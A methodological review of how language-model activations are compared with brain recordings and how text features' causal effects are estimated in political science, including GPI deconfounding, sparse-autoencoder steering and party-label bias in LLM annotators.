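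The directions that predict the brain are not those that account for most of the variation in the model. A model can therefore have a high brain score even if most of what it represents has little to do with the brain recording. The number of predictive dimensions may also be small because the recordings are too coarse or noisy to reveal more. This pattern isn't evidence that a model has learned anything, because a GPT-2 with random weights showed it too.

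The selected dimensions contained more information about loudness than an equal number of principal components, even though the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to linguistic features in the dimensions that vary with loudness and so help to predict responses to speech. They conclude that successful prediction alone cannot show which feature is responsible.

The dimensions found for one group of people worked well for someone outside the group, so they are unlikely to reflect the peculiarities of individual brains. But all the participants in a dataset heard the same speech, so the dimensions could still reflect features of that speech, such as its changes in loudness.

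### Prediction, word meaning or useful features

If a model does predict activity that reflects language processing, the reason could be that the brain, like the model, predicts the next word. Or brain activity might mostly follow the meanings of words, which a model can represent without processing sentences the way the brain does. Antonello and Huth offer a third explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), models discover rich linguistic features as a by-product of learning to predict words. The brain could need the same features for understanding, whether or not it predicts anything. All three can account for a correlation between next-word accuracy and brain scores, so that correlation cannot distinguish between them.

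Kauf and colleagues found that changing meaning affects brain scores more than changing word order, which seems to suggest that the scores depend more on word meaning than on grammar. But they used shuffled splits and the passage data. The Los Angeles group found that position and number of words accounted for about 55 percent of the variance that GloVe vectors explained in those data. The same two features accounted for more than 80 percent of the variance explained by a representation of syntax, which the group built by averaging GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content words. This leaves little variance in the dataset for comparing meaning and grammar.

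Yang and colleagues tested word meaning with fastText, whose vectors ignore context. In all three languages, fastText predicted brain activity at least as well as the last layer of multilingual BERT. Context still helped in the English data. In 46 of the 416 brain regions, BERT's last layer explained variance that its own context-free input vectors did not, while the input vectors added nothing to the last layer in any region.

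BERT had little context to use in this comparison, because it received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. In Nakagi and colleagues' study of conversation, predictions kept improving as context increased up to 32 seconds. Yang and colleagues also note that *The Little Prince* has a simple plot and grammar, so word meaning may predict unusually well there.

The researchers tested the next-word explanation by comparing brain scores with surprisal in each layer. Brain scores did not rise as surprisal fell towards the last layer. This counts against a simple relation between the two, but it is weak evidence against prediction in the brain. The researchers calculated surprisal for each middle layer by passing its activations to a component of BERT that had been trained only on the last layer. A middle layer could contain plenty of information about the missing word in a form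 that this component cannot use.

Guo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break GPT2-XL's activations into 16,384 features per layer. GPT-4 labelled each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction or other, and two people checked a sample. The researchers then predicted fMRI recordings of eight people who had listened to about six hours of stories, holding out complete stories. The results for layer 24 were:

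| Features used | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.304 |
| Semantic | 0.285 |
| Random selection, same number as semantic | 0.198 |
| Syntactic | 0.127 |
| Related to prediction | 0.087 |
| Lexical | 0.019 |

Semantic features alone recovered 94 percent of the full score, but they also made up 41 percent of all features, compared with 11 percent for lexical ones. A random selection of the same size recovered 65 percent of the score, so much of that success doesn't require semantic features in particular. A second random selection, which matched the semantic features in variance, reached 0.213, so neither the number of features nor their variance explains the whole advantage. Neither control rules out that position or the number of words explains part of the advantage.

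Guo and colleagues ran a more distinctive test of where in the brain each kind of meaning matters. They took predictions from earlier neuroscience, such as that spatial features should predict activity in the angular gyrus, and compared them with the results for five kinds of meaning in five regions. The rank correlation between the predictions and the results was 0.72. This is harder to explain by a difference in the number of features, because a feature has to predict well in the right places. The result supports an account based on meaning, but it is consistent with both Antonello and Huth's explanation and one in which the brain predicts meanings.

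Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used named properties instead of features that needed labels. Four language models scored each content word in context on 65 properties, such as colour, motion and fear. The researchers compared these scores with activations from LLaMA2-7B in predicting the brain activity of seven people listening to stories. If $r_L^2$, $r_S^2$ and $r_{L+S}^2$ are the shares of variance explained by the language model, the semantic properties and both together, the shared part is

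$$r_L^2 + r_S^2 - r_{L+S}^2 = 0.039 + 0.028 - 0.039 = 0.028$$

which is 71 percent of what LLaMA2-7B explains. The properties therefore added almost nothing to the model, whereas the model retained a part of its own, some of which may come from its much longer context.

Some of the 71 percent of the model's score that is shared with the word properties may come from the number of words rather than their meaning. The researchers added up the property scores of all the words heard during each scan, so the totals also depend on how many content words there were. Kolling and Toneva examine how this affects the correlations between the properties, but they do not correct the 71 percent for the number of words. A regression that included the number of words as a feature would show how much of the shared part remains.

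### The same confounds in similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between texts and fits no weights, but it has the same problem with simple features. Take four sentences with 4, 5, 12 and 13 words. The first and third are about cooking, the second and fourth about sailing. Suppose a brain region responds only to length, and the distance between two responses is 0.1 for each word of difference. In the model, the distance is the same plus 0.2 if the topics differ:

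| Pair of sentences | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, although the region has no information about topic. A researcher can avoid this error by using sentences of equal length or by removing the effect of length from both sets of distances. Either remedy requires knowing which confounder to look for.

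The analysis can also miss information that the model and the brain share. If both represent topic and length, but topic produces the largest distances in one and length in the other, the correlation may be low. Even a high correlation would not show that the brain and the model compute this information in the same way.

### Whether the right model would win

Researchers can check a method for comparing models with a test called model recovery. They generate simulated brain recordings from one model's activations, add noise, and score several models, including that one, against the result. If the method works, the model that generated the recordings should score highest.

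It may not. Suppose a simulated voxel follows just one of the 100 features in Model A, and the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, so that the noise ceiling is about 0.32. A researcher has 300 scans to fit an ordinary regression without a penalty. If the features are independent and normally distributed, errors in the estimated weights add noise to Model A's predictions with a variance of about

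$$9 \times \frac{100}{300 - 100 - 1} \approx 4.5$$

Model A's predictions then have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{(1+4.5) \times 10} \approx 0.13$ with new recordings. Model B, which has only the relevant feature, reaches about 0.31. The wrong model predicts much better because it has fewer weights to estimate. A penalty on large weights would narrow the gap, but the model with the highest score still might not be the one that produced the data. Paris and Finn's results show a similar effect in real recordings, where the reduced activations often predicted better than the full ones.

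Two different models can also get the same score. If one contains the numbers $p$ and $q$ and the other contains $p+q$ and $p-q$, a linear regression can turn either pair into the other, so with enough data their scores will be equal. But a later layer that works on one number at a time would compute different things from each pair. So even if all three premises were true, a high score would not establish that the model and the brain process language in similar ways.

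### Changing the sentences

Interventions can test more than a correlation can, but what they show depends on which system the researcher changes. Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that should drive or suppress activity in the brain's language network. They changed the text that people read, not the model or the brain directly. Guo and colleagues cite this work as showing that sentences chosen this way causally drive the network.

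Choosing sentences to produce a particular brain response is a harder test of a model than predicting responses to a fixed set, because researchers search for extreme cases, where a model that had learned a shortcut might fail. Success is also useful to anyone who wants to produce that response. But sentences differ in many ways at once. If the brain network responds strongly to unusual wording, any predictor that detects unusual wording could choose effective sentences, whether or not it resembles the brain. To find out which property drives the response, researchers would need sentences that differ in that property and match in the others.

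Guo and colleagues intervened on the activations they gave to the encoding model. When they replaced semantic features with their average values, brain activity became harder to predict. This shows that the prediction depended on those features, but the intervention changed nothing in the brain. The reported size of the effect also cannot be taken at face value, because the explained variance reportedly fell by 0.14 although the full model explained only 0.092.

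### Training a model to predict the brain badly

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervened on language models to test whether a model needs the information that predicts brain activity in order to be good at language. They used BERT, the small version of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

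The method is a form of adversarial removal. It replaces the concept probe with a component that predicts the scans. The model is also still trained to predict words, so that it does not simply lose its ability to process text.

Such training could damage a model in ways unrelated to the brain. As a control, Merlin and Toneva used the same text and the same kind of adversarial training on a second version of each model, but permuted the order of the scans so that they no longer matched the words. Training on the mismatched scans should not specifically remove information about how people respond to particular words.

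The researchers counted a comparison as successful only if the first version predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control and the two did not differ significantly in predicting words. With BERT and the Harry Potter data, the comparisons for six of the eight participants met both conditions, and they excluded the models for the other two. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to study successful removal, but it can bias the result, because removal may succeed most often where training changed the model most. A non-significant difference in word prediction also does not show that the two versions predicted words equally well.

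Merlin and Toneva then compared the versions on more than 200 linguistic datasets. Averaged over the combinations of model and recordings, the control did better significantly more often. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it was not quite significant with Harry Potter ($p = 0.055$), and the results were inconsistent with the Moth stories, where removal worked for only three of the six participants.

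The researchers conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. But the benchmark measures competence by training probes on the model's activations, so a lower score means that certain properties have become harder to decode, not that the model uses language less well. The only ability the researchers measured through the model's output was word prediction, and they counted a comparison only if word prediction stayed about the same.

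The procedure itself would also be expected to reduce decodability. Brain activity during reading varies with word meaning and sentence length, so a model trained to remove whatever predicts that activity should lose some information about both, and the benchmark includes tests of word content and sentence length. The permuted scans do not control for this, because they no longer carry usable information about meaning or length. A more informative control would remove simple features such as length and position to the same degree, then test whether removing the remaining brain-related information does further damage.

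Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models beat the control in every setting, but only the control had undergone adversarial training, so the models differed from it in two ways. They beat the original models in most settings but not all. Training the same models to predict permuted scans, without adversarial training, would test whether the improvement depends on pairing the words with the right scans.

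## Counterfactual designs in political science

Political scientists also study how people respond to texts, but they usually measure opinions instead of brain activity. For example, a researcher can test whether a candidate's military background changes how voters rate the candidate by showing people biographies of candidates and asking for a rating from 0 to 100.

### One feature in a whole text

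Let $T$ be 1 for a biography that mentions a military background and 0 for one that doesn't. Let $U$ stand for everything else in the biography that affects ratings, such as the candidate's education or the length of the text. If $Y_i(t,u)$ is the rating that person $i$ would give a biography with features $t$ and $u$, the estimand is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(1, U_i) - Y_i(0, U_i)\big]$$

This is a causal concept effect with a person in place of the model. But the same person can't read both versions for the first time, so the researcher has to compare different people. Assigning biographies at random makes the people who read about veterans similar, on average, to those who read about other candidates.

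Random assignment doesn't make the biographies alike, though. Suppose a military background adds 4 points to a rating and having held public office adds 10, and that the veterans in the collection are more likely to have held office. The average ratings in this invented example are:

| | Has held office | Has not held office |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 64 (80 biographies) | 54 (20 biographies) |
| Not a veteran | 60 (30 biographies) | 50 (70 biographies) |

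In each column, veterans score 4 points higher. But veterans average 62 overall and everyone else averages 53, so the simple difference in means is 9 points. Recruiting more respondents would not help, because the estimate would only get closer to 9.

The 9 points are a causal effect, but of reading a random biography of a veteran instead of a random biography of a non-veteran. Anyone who knows which candidates have held office can compare within the columns and get the right answer. However, a biography has many other features that nobody has recorded.

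A researcher could instead write two versions of one biography that differ only in military background. That removes the imbalance, but the result may hold only for that biography, and the edit raises the same problems as changing the gender on a CV.

### Biographies from Wikipedia

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Fong and Grimmer ran in 2016. They collected 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates and asked 1,886 people to each rate up to four, chosen at random, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They used a statistical model to find ten features in the data, rather than choosing the features in advance, and then estimated how strongly each one was associated with the ratings. The feature that corresponded to military experience was associated with significantly higher ratings.

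Two of the biographies show why this association is hard to interpret. Anthony Higgins went to Yale and Harvard Law School and served briefly in the US Army in 1864. Benjamin Tappan has no military background and trained as a printer and engraver. His biography is much longer and covers his parents, brothers, wife and son. If readers prefer Higgins, the reason could be his army service, Harvard or the shorter text.

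The difference in means equals $\tau$ only if every other feature is either equally common in biographies with and without a military background or has no effect on ratings. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), Fong and Grimmer treat these other features as unknown functions of the text. According to Imai and Nakamura, Fong and Grimmer recommend estimating each text's topics and adjusting only for those that are not themselves functions of the feature under study. For example, only a veteran's biography can mention a military medal, so adjusting for medals would remove part of the effect of a military background. Imai and Nakamura object that researchers can't reliably tell which topics are safe to adjust for, because any estimated topic may be entangled with the feature.

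Another solution is to control which features occur together. For the 2023 paper, Fong and Grimmer studied how American commitments to Hong Kong affect support for helping the protesters there. They wrote roughly 15 versions of a passage on each of seven subjects, including the commitments, the protesters' bravery and the threat from China. They then joined two or three passages at random to generate 555,660 texts. Using many versions makes it less likely that one odd phrase explains the result. However, if all the passages about commitments were more formal than the rest, the estimate would still include the effect of formality.

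### From a text to a measure

Every analysis of this kind needs a rule that turns a text into a value of $T$. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call this rule the codebook function, $g$. To record whether a candidate is a lawyer, $g$ could be a search for the word "lawyer", a search for a longer list of terms that includes "attorney" and "law school", or a judgment by people who read each biography. Egami, Fong and colleagues argue that no single $g$ is correct for every question, but that researchers should check whether the texts it picks out fit its label. A rule labelled "military background" that detects only the word "army" would fail this check.

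Researchers often develop $g$ by reading some of the texts or running an algorithm on them. Egami and colleagues show that using the same data to develop $g$ and estimate effects causes two problems.

The more familiar problem is overfitting. If an algorithm proposes 100 features and none of them affects ratings, about five will still pass a significance test at the 5 percent level by chance, and a researcher who reports those five as effects will be wrong.

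The other problem is that one respondent's treatment can depend on what other respondents read. Suppose an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which biographies belong together. If respondent 12 had read a different biography, the algorithm might have merged military service and police work into one feature. Respondent 40, who read a police chief's biography, would then count as treated, although neither respondent 40 nor the biography had changed. Methods for causal inference normally assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. Using the ratings to define the features breaks this assumption, and without further assumptions nobody can work out whether the estimate is biased or how variable it is.

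Egami and colleagues solve this by splitting the data. The researcher develops $g$ on one part, fixes it, and estimates the effect on the other, which works like a fresh experiment. A false feature that looked significant in the first part has only a 5 percent chance of passing the test in the second. The estimate is less precise, however, because using half the data makes its standard error about 1.4 times as large.

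The same precaution, splitting the sample, applies when a language model looks for the differences between groups. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, study experiments in which the text is the outcome, such as open-ended answers from people who did or did not receive a treatment. A language model reads some of the texts and suggests themes that differ between the two groups. A person then scores the remaining texts for each theme without knowing which group they come from. Splitting the sample protects against overfitting, but the model could still misapply its own labels, so a person does the scoring.

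### Using the activations of the model that wrote the text

Imai and Nakamura assume that the researcher already has a feature in mind. Their problem is $U$, the unrecorded features. They have an open language model write the biographies, or repeat existing ones word for word, and save its activations. If the model always picks the most probable token, its activations determine the text, so every feature of the biography, including those nobody has thought of, is a function of the saved representation $R$.

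It would be natural to adjust for $R$ directly, but this fails because $R$ determines the military background as well. Adjustment requires overlap, which means that texts with any given set of other features must sometimes have the feature under study and sometimes lack it:

$$0 < P(T = 1 \mid U = u) < 1$$

If a researcher compares only texts with the same $R$, either all of them describe veterans or none do, so the researcher can't compare texts that do with texts that don't. This happens because activations hold everything in the text, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, which also makes probe scores hard to interpret.

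Imai and Nakamura therefore look for a summary of $R$ that keeps what they need to adjust for and leaves out the military background. They call this summary a deconfounder, $f(R)$, and their method GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI). It works as follows:

1. Have the language model write or repeat each biography, and save the activation of the last token in its last layer. For Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
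2. Show each biography to a randomly chosen respondent and record the rating $Y$.
3. Code each biography for military background, $T$.
4. On one part of the data, train a neural network to predict the ratings. Its first part computes $f(R)$. Two separate branches then predict the rating, $\mu_1$ for biographies with a military background and $\mu_0$ for those without.
5. Train another predictor to estimate the propensity score $\pi$, the probability of a military background given $f(R)$.
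6. Combine the predictions on data that neither predictor has seen, then swap the parts of the data and repeat.

In step 4, the researcher sends each biography to the right branch, so $f(R)$ can help predict the rating without containing the military background. Earlier methods also train the representation to predict the treatment, which pushes the propensity scores towards 0 or 1. But GPI's training doesn't prevent $f(R)$ from carrying information about the treatment, so researchers still have to check the propensity scores.

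The final estimate averages this quantity over all the biographies:

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 + \frac{T\,(Y - \mu_1)}{\pi} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y - \mu_0)}{1 - \pi}$$

Suppose the network predicts a rating of 60 for a veteran's biography and 56 for the same biography without the military background, and the actual rating is 65. The biography contributes 4 + 5/0.25 = 24 to the average if its propensity score is 0.25, but 4 + 5/0.01 = 504 if the score is 0.01. A few biographies with scores near zero can therefore dominate the average, which is the practical reason for requiring overlap.

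### When one feature can change alone

The method's key assumption is separability, which requires that the other features neither determine the feature under study nor change when that feature changes. Separability implies overlap.

In Imai and Nakamura's example, a researcher studying male pronouns can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession, even if most lawyers in the collection are men. But changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so a researcher can't isolate the effect of the title if pronouns also affect readers. Similarly, a researcher studying military background can't remove the military service from a biography and keep the military medal.

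Propensity scores close to 0 or 1 suggest a violation, as does a high IOSS, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how far the ranges of the deconfounder and the treatment depend on each other. Researchers can test more directly by having a person or a language model change only the military background, then collecting new ratings and checking whether the estimate stays about the same.

Good overlap shows that the deconfounder doesn't contain too much information, but the first two checks can miss one that contains too little. If the network learned nothing useful and $f(R)$ were pure noise, the propensity scores would all be close to the overall share of veterans, and overlap would look perfect. But the estimate would be little better than the simple difference in means.

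### Simulations and a reanalysis

To test GPI where they knew the answer, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies and computed artificial ratings from the texts. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points in every case. They varied how strongly two other features, a topic and the text's sentiment, affected the ratings. In half of the tests, the treatment was a military background. In the other half, it was a topic whose key words overlapped heavily with those of the confounding topic, so that separability probably failed. The table shows the average error of each estimate:

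| Separability | Effect of the other features | Difference in means | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Weak | 3.6 | −0.3 |
| Holds | Moderate | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| Holds | Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 |
| Fails | Weak | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Fails | Moderate | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Fails | Strong | 44.0 | 76.3 |

When separability held, GPI removed most of the bias, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect in 88 to 95 percent of the runs. But with strong confounding, the remaining error was about as large as the effect. When separability failed, GPI did worse than making no adjustment, and its intervals never contained the true effect.

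GPI also had much smaller errors than two earlier methods based on BERT when the confounding was strong. Imai and Nakamura attribute this advantage to using the true representation of the text instead of estimating one. But GPI also used a much larger language model and trained the deconfounder differently, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. GPI did at least as well when Llama repeated an existing text, which suggests that a researcher doesn't need the activations that originally produced it.

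They then applied GPI to Fong and Grimmer's real ratings. They counted a biography as military if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", and 362 of the 5,291 ratings were of such biographies.

| Method | Effect of a military background (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPI | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, predicted ratings only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, with propensity scores | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

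The GPI estimate is the only believable one. An effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is implausible, and every propensity score from the BERT methods was below 0.01 or above 0.99. But the GPI estimate could still be wrong. Imai and Nakamura's comparison leaves out the simple difference in means, so readers can't tell how much the adjustment changed the result. The interval may be too narrow because it assumes the ratings are independent, although many respondents rated several biographies and many biographies received several ratings. It also isn't centred on the estimate, although the paper's formula implies it should be. The keyword rule would miss a naval officer whose biography used none of the three words, but would count a civilian who campaigned against military spending.

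The Hong Kong experiment allows a better check because Fong and Grimmer randomised the features themselves, so an ordinary regression should give estimates close to the true effects.

| Method | Effect in December 2019 | Effect in October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the randomised features | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GPI | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| BERT, predicted ratings only | 26.6 | 1.7 |
| BERT, with propensity scores | 24.4 | 2.8 |

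GPI came close both times, but the BERT methods were far off in 2019. In 2020 all the methods roughly agreed, though GPI's interval included zero and the regression's did not. The design had already removed most of the confounding, so these results show that GPI adds little error of its own, which is an easier test than correcting for strong confounding in non-randomised texts.

A respondent who skims the biography of Higgins may not notice his military background. Imai and Nakamura extend their method to estimate the effect of *noticing* the feature. In the simplest case, they divide the effect of the text on the rating by its effect on the share of people who notice. If a military background raises ratings by 4 points and the share who perceive one by 80 percentage points, the effect on those who notice because of the text is 4/0.8 = 5 points. This assumes that the text affects people only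 through what they notice, which Imai and Nakamura concede may not be credible in some cases.

### Finding and varying features with sparse autoencoders

GPI starts from a feature that the researcher can name. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to suggest features and then to vary them. One of their examples is a collection of public comments at Californian council meetings, each with a label for civility. The procedure has five steps:

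1. Compute the SAE features of each comment and train a linear probe to find those that best predict civility.
2. Read the descriptions of the highest-ranked features and choose the ones worth testing.
3. Have a language model respond to a text while steering it along the chosen feature's direction, at 25 different strengths.
4. Discard incoherent responses, and measure how strongly the feature is present in the others from the angle between the model's activations and the feature's direction.
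5. Compare the fifth of the responses in which the feature is strongest with the fifth in which it is weakest.

In a real experiment, people would read these responses and rate them. Feldman and colleagues allow that steering may change more than the chosen feature. Steering a comment towards politeness might also make it longer, for example, so they want to adjust for the rest of the text. They represent that text with an embedding, a list of numbers from another language model. They then face the same problem as Imai and Nakamura, because a classifier could use the embedding to predict almost perfectly which group a response belonged to.

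Their solution is residualisation. For each number $x_j$ in the embedding, they predict its value from the treatment group and subtract the prediction:

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - \hat{x}_j(T)$$

In effect, this subtracts the group's average. The adjusted embedding reveals much less about the treatment, which restores overlap. A simpler version drops the direction along which the embeddings vary most, which held much of the information about the treatment.

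Residualisation corrects the lack of overlap, but it can also remove the difference for which the researcher needed to adjust. Return to the example in which 80 percent of veterans and 30 percent of other candidates had held office. Code office as 1 or 0 and subtract each group's average. Veterans now have a value of 0.2 or −0.8, and other candidates have 0.7 or −0.3. All four average ratings then fit the equation

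$$Y = 53 + 9T + 10\,\tilde{x}$$

Adjusting linearly for the residualised feature therefore gives an effect of 9 points, the same wrong answer as the simple difference in means. The information that veterans had held office more often was in the averages, and the subtraction removed it.

Feldman and colleagues reduce this danger by using only original texts that produced at least one response in each group and weighting the responses to balance them. Other differences introduced by the steering remain. They prove that the bias is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the other features still differ between the groups after the adjustment, and $L$ measures how strongly the outcome responds to those features. With no adjustment, the office example has $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 10$, so the bound is 10 points, while the actual error is 5. The bound is reassuring only when $\delta$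 is small, and a researcher who hasn't measured the other features can't easily check whether it is.

In their simulations, Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three models from 2024 and set the true average effect to 5. Adjusting for residualised embeddings gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the original ones. But the researchers computed the outcomes from the residualised embeddings instead of having people rate the texts. The averages of these embeddings hardly differ between the groups, so the office problem could not arise. The simulations therefore show that residualisation prevents the failure that occurs when the controls reveal the treatment, but they don't test whether it corrects for side effects of steering.

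### Party labels and language models as coders

Political scientists also use language models in place of human coders, for example to label thousands of statements as favourable or unfavourable to immigration. Having the model as the respondent removes some of the earlier difficulties. A researcher can show it the same statement with and without a change, in a fresh session each time, and observe both potential outcomes.

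In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated with language models an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on people in 2018. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed any mention of a party, and added party labels at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Ten human coders then marked each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They judged statements to be more positive when labelled as the Greens' and more negative when labelled as the far-right Freedom Party's. The labels of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

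Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model judged every statement with each of the four party labels and with none, ten times over, and the researchers kept the majority answer. The table shows how the labels changed the probability of each answer, in percentage points. (The figure of −1.3 follows from the other two in its row.)

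| Party label | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The models were about 30 points more likely to call a statement positive if it was labelled as coming from the Greens than if the same words were labelled as coming from the Freedom Party. The label of the centre-right People's Party had a small negative effect, significant only in regressions that accounted for differences between statements. The labels still had an effect when the researchers told the models to ignore them.

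If researchers use a language model to compare parties and leave the party names in the text, some of the measured difference between the Greens and the Freedom Party will come from what the model associates with the names. Removing the names helps, but a statement's wording may still reveal the party.

Whether the shift counts as a bias depends on the task. "Modern and objective" is vague, and a reader who knows the speaker's party can reasonably guess what the policy would be. The party label is therefore useful if the researcher wants to know what the party meant, but a source of error if the researcher wants to code the words alone.

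Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that the models are more sensitive to party labels than people are. In an earlier version, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), they report that the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 22 points for people and 45.6 points for models. The second figure is much larger than 13.9 because it comes from a different regression, which gives each statement its own baseline and describes the shift for a typical statement. But the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Such regressions measure an effect relative to the variation they can't explain, and there is less unexplained variation when a model gives nearly the same answer every time than when ten people disagree.

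All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the effect may have changed since. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested a related kind of label by telling models that a moral judgment was either their own past view or someone else's suggestion. Three older models adopted the judgment in 80 to 100 percent of cases when it was supposedly their own, and in 29 to 47 percent when it was supposedly someone else's. The difference was much smaller in five newer models. This is a reason to repeat the party-label experiment on current models before relying on its numbers, but it doesn't show that party labels no longer matter. *Polistemics* (2026) compares named and anonymous parties as part of its evaluation of models on German and Dutch politics.

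A shift in the answers also does not show how the model used the label. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) makes this point about an experiment by Germani and Spitale, in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when these were attributed to "a person from China". Germani and Spitale call this anti-Chinese bias. For party labels, the next step would be to intervene on the model's activations, as Tam (2026) does in *The Amplifying Mirror* with a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B.

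### Effects on voters and effects on models

An experiment on people and an experiment on a model can use the same texts and still estimate different quantities. The first estimates $\tau$, an average over both people and texts, and the second estimates the causal concept effect, an average over texts for that one model. Using either estimate in place of the other requires further evidence.

The Social Democrats' label had no detectable effect on the Austrian study's human coders, but it made the models' judgments more positive. A researcher who had tested only the models would have predicted an effect on the coders that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer did not find, while results from the coders alone would have given no reason to remove the label before using the models.

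Imai and Nakamura's analysis estimates an effect on voters and uses Llama's activations only to describe the texts. The estimate of 4.9 points measures how people responded, and it would be the same even if Llama gave veterans no advantage when asked for its own ratings.

A model can match the average effect among voters and still be wrong where the mix of voters differs. Suppose a military background raises a candidate's rating by 12 points among half of voters and lowers it by 4 points among the rest, for an average effect of 4. A model that adds 4 points to every veteran's rating matches that average. In a district where only a quarter of voters belong to the first group, the true average is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, but the model still predicts 4.

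The same risk arises when researchers use a model's labels as data in a causal analysis. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) estimated how a news article's sentiment towards its topic affects the ideology readers perceive in it, once with human labels and once with labels from language models. Both analyses showed an effect on strongly partisan topics, but models without special training systematically overstated its size. For one group of election-related articles, the models' labels showed an effect that the human labels did not. Training the models on human labels reduced the difference between the estimates but did not eliminate it.
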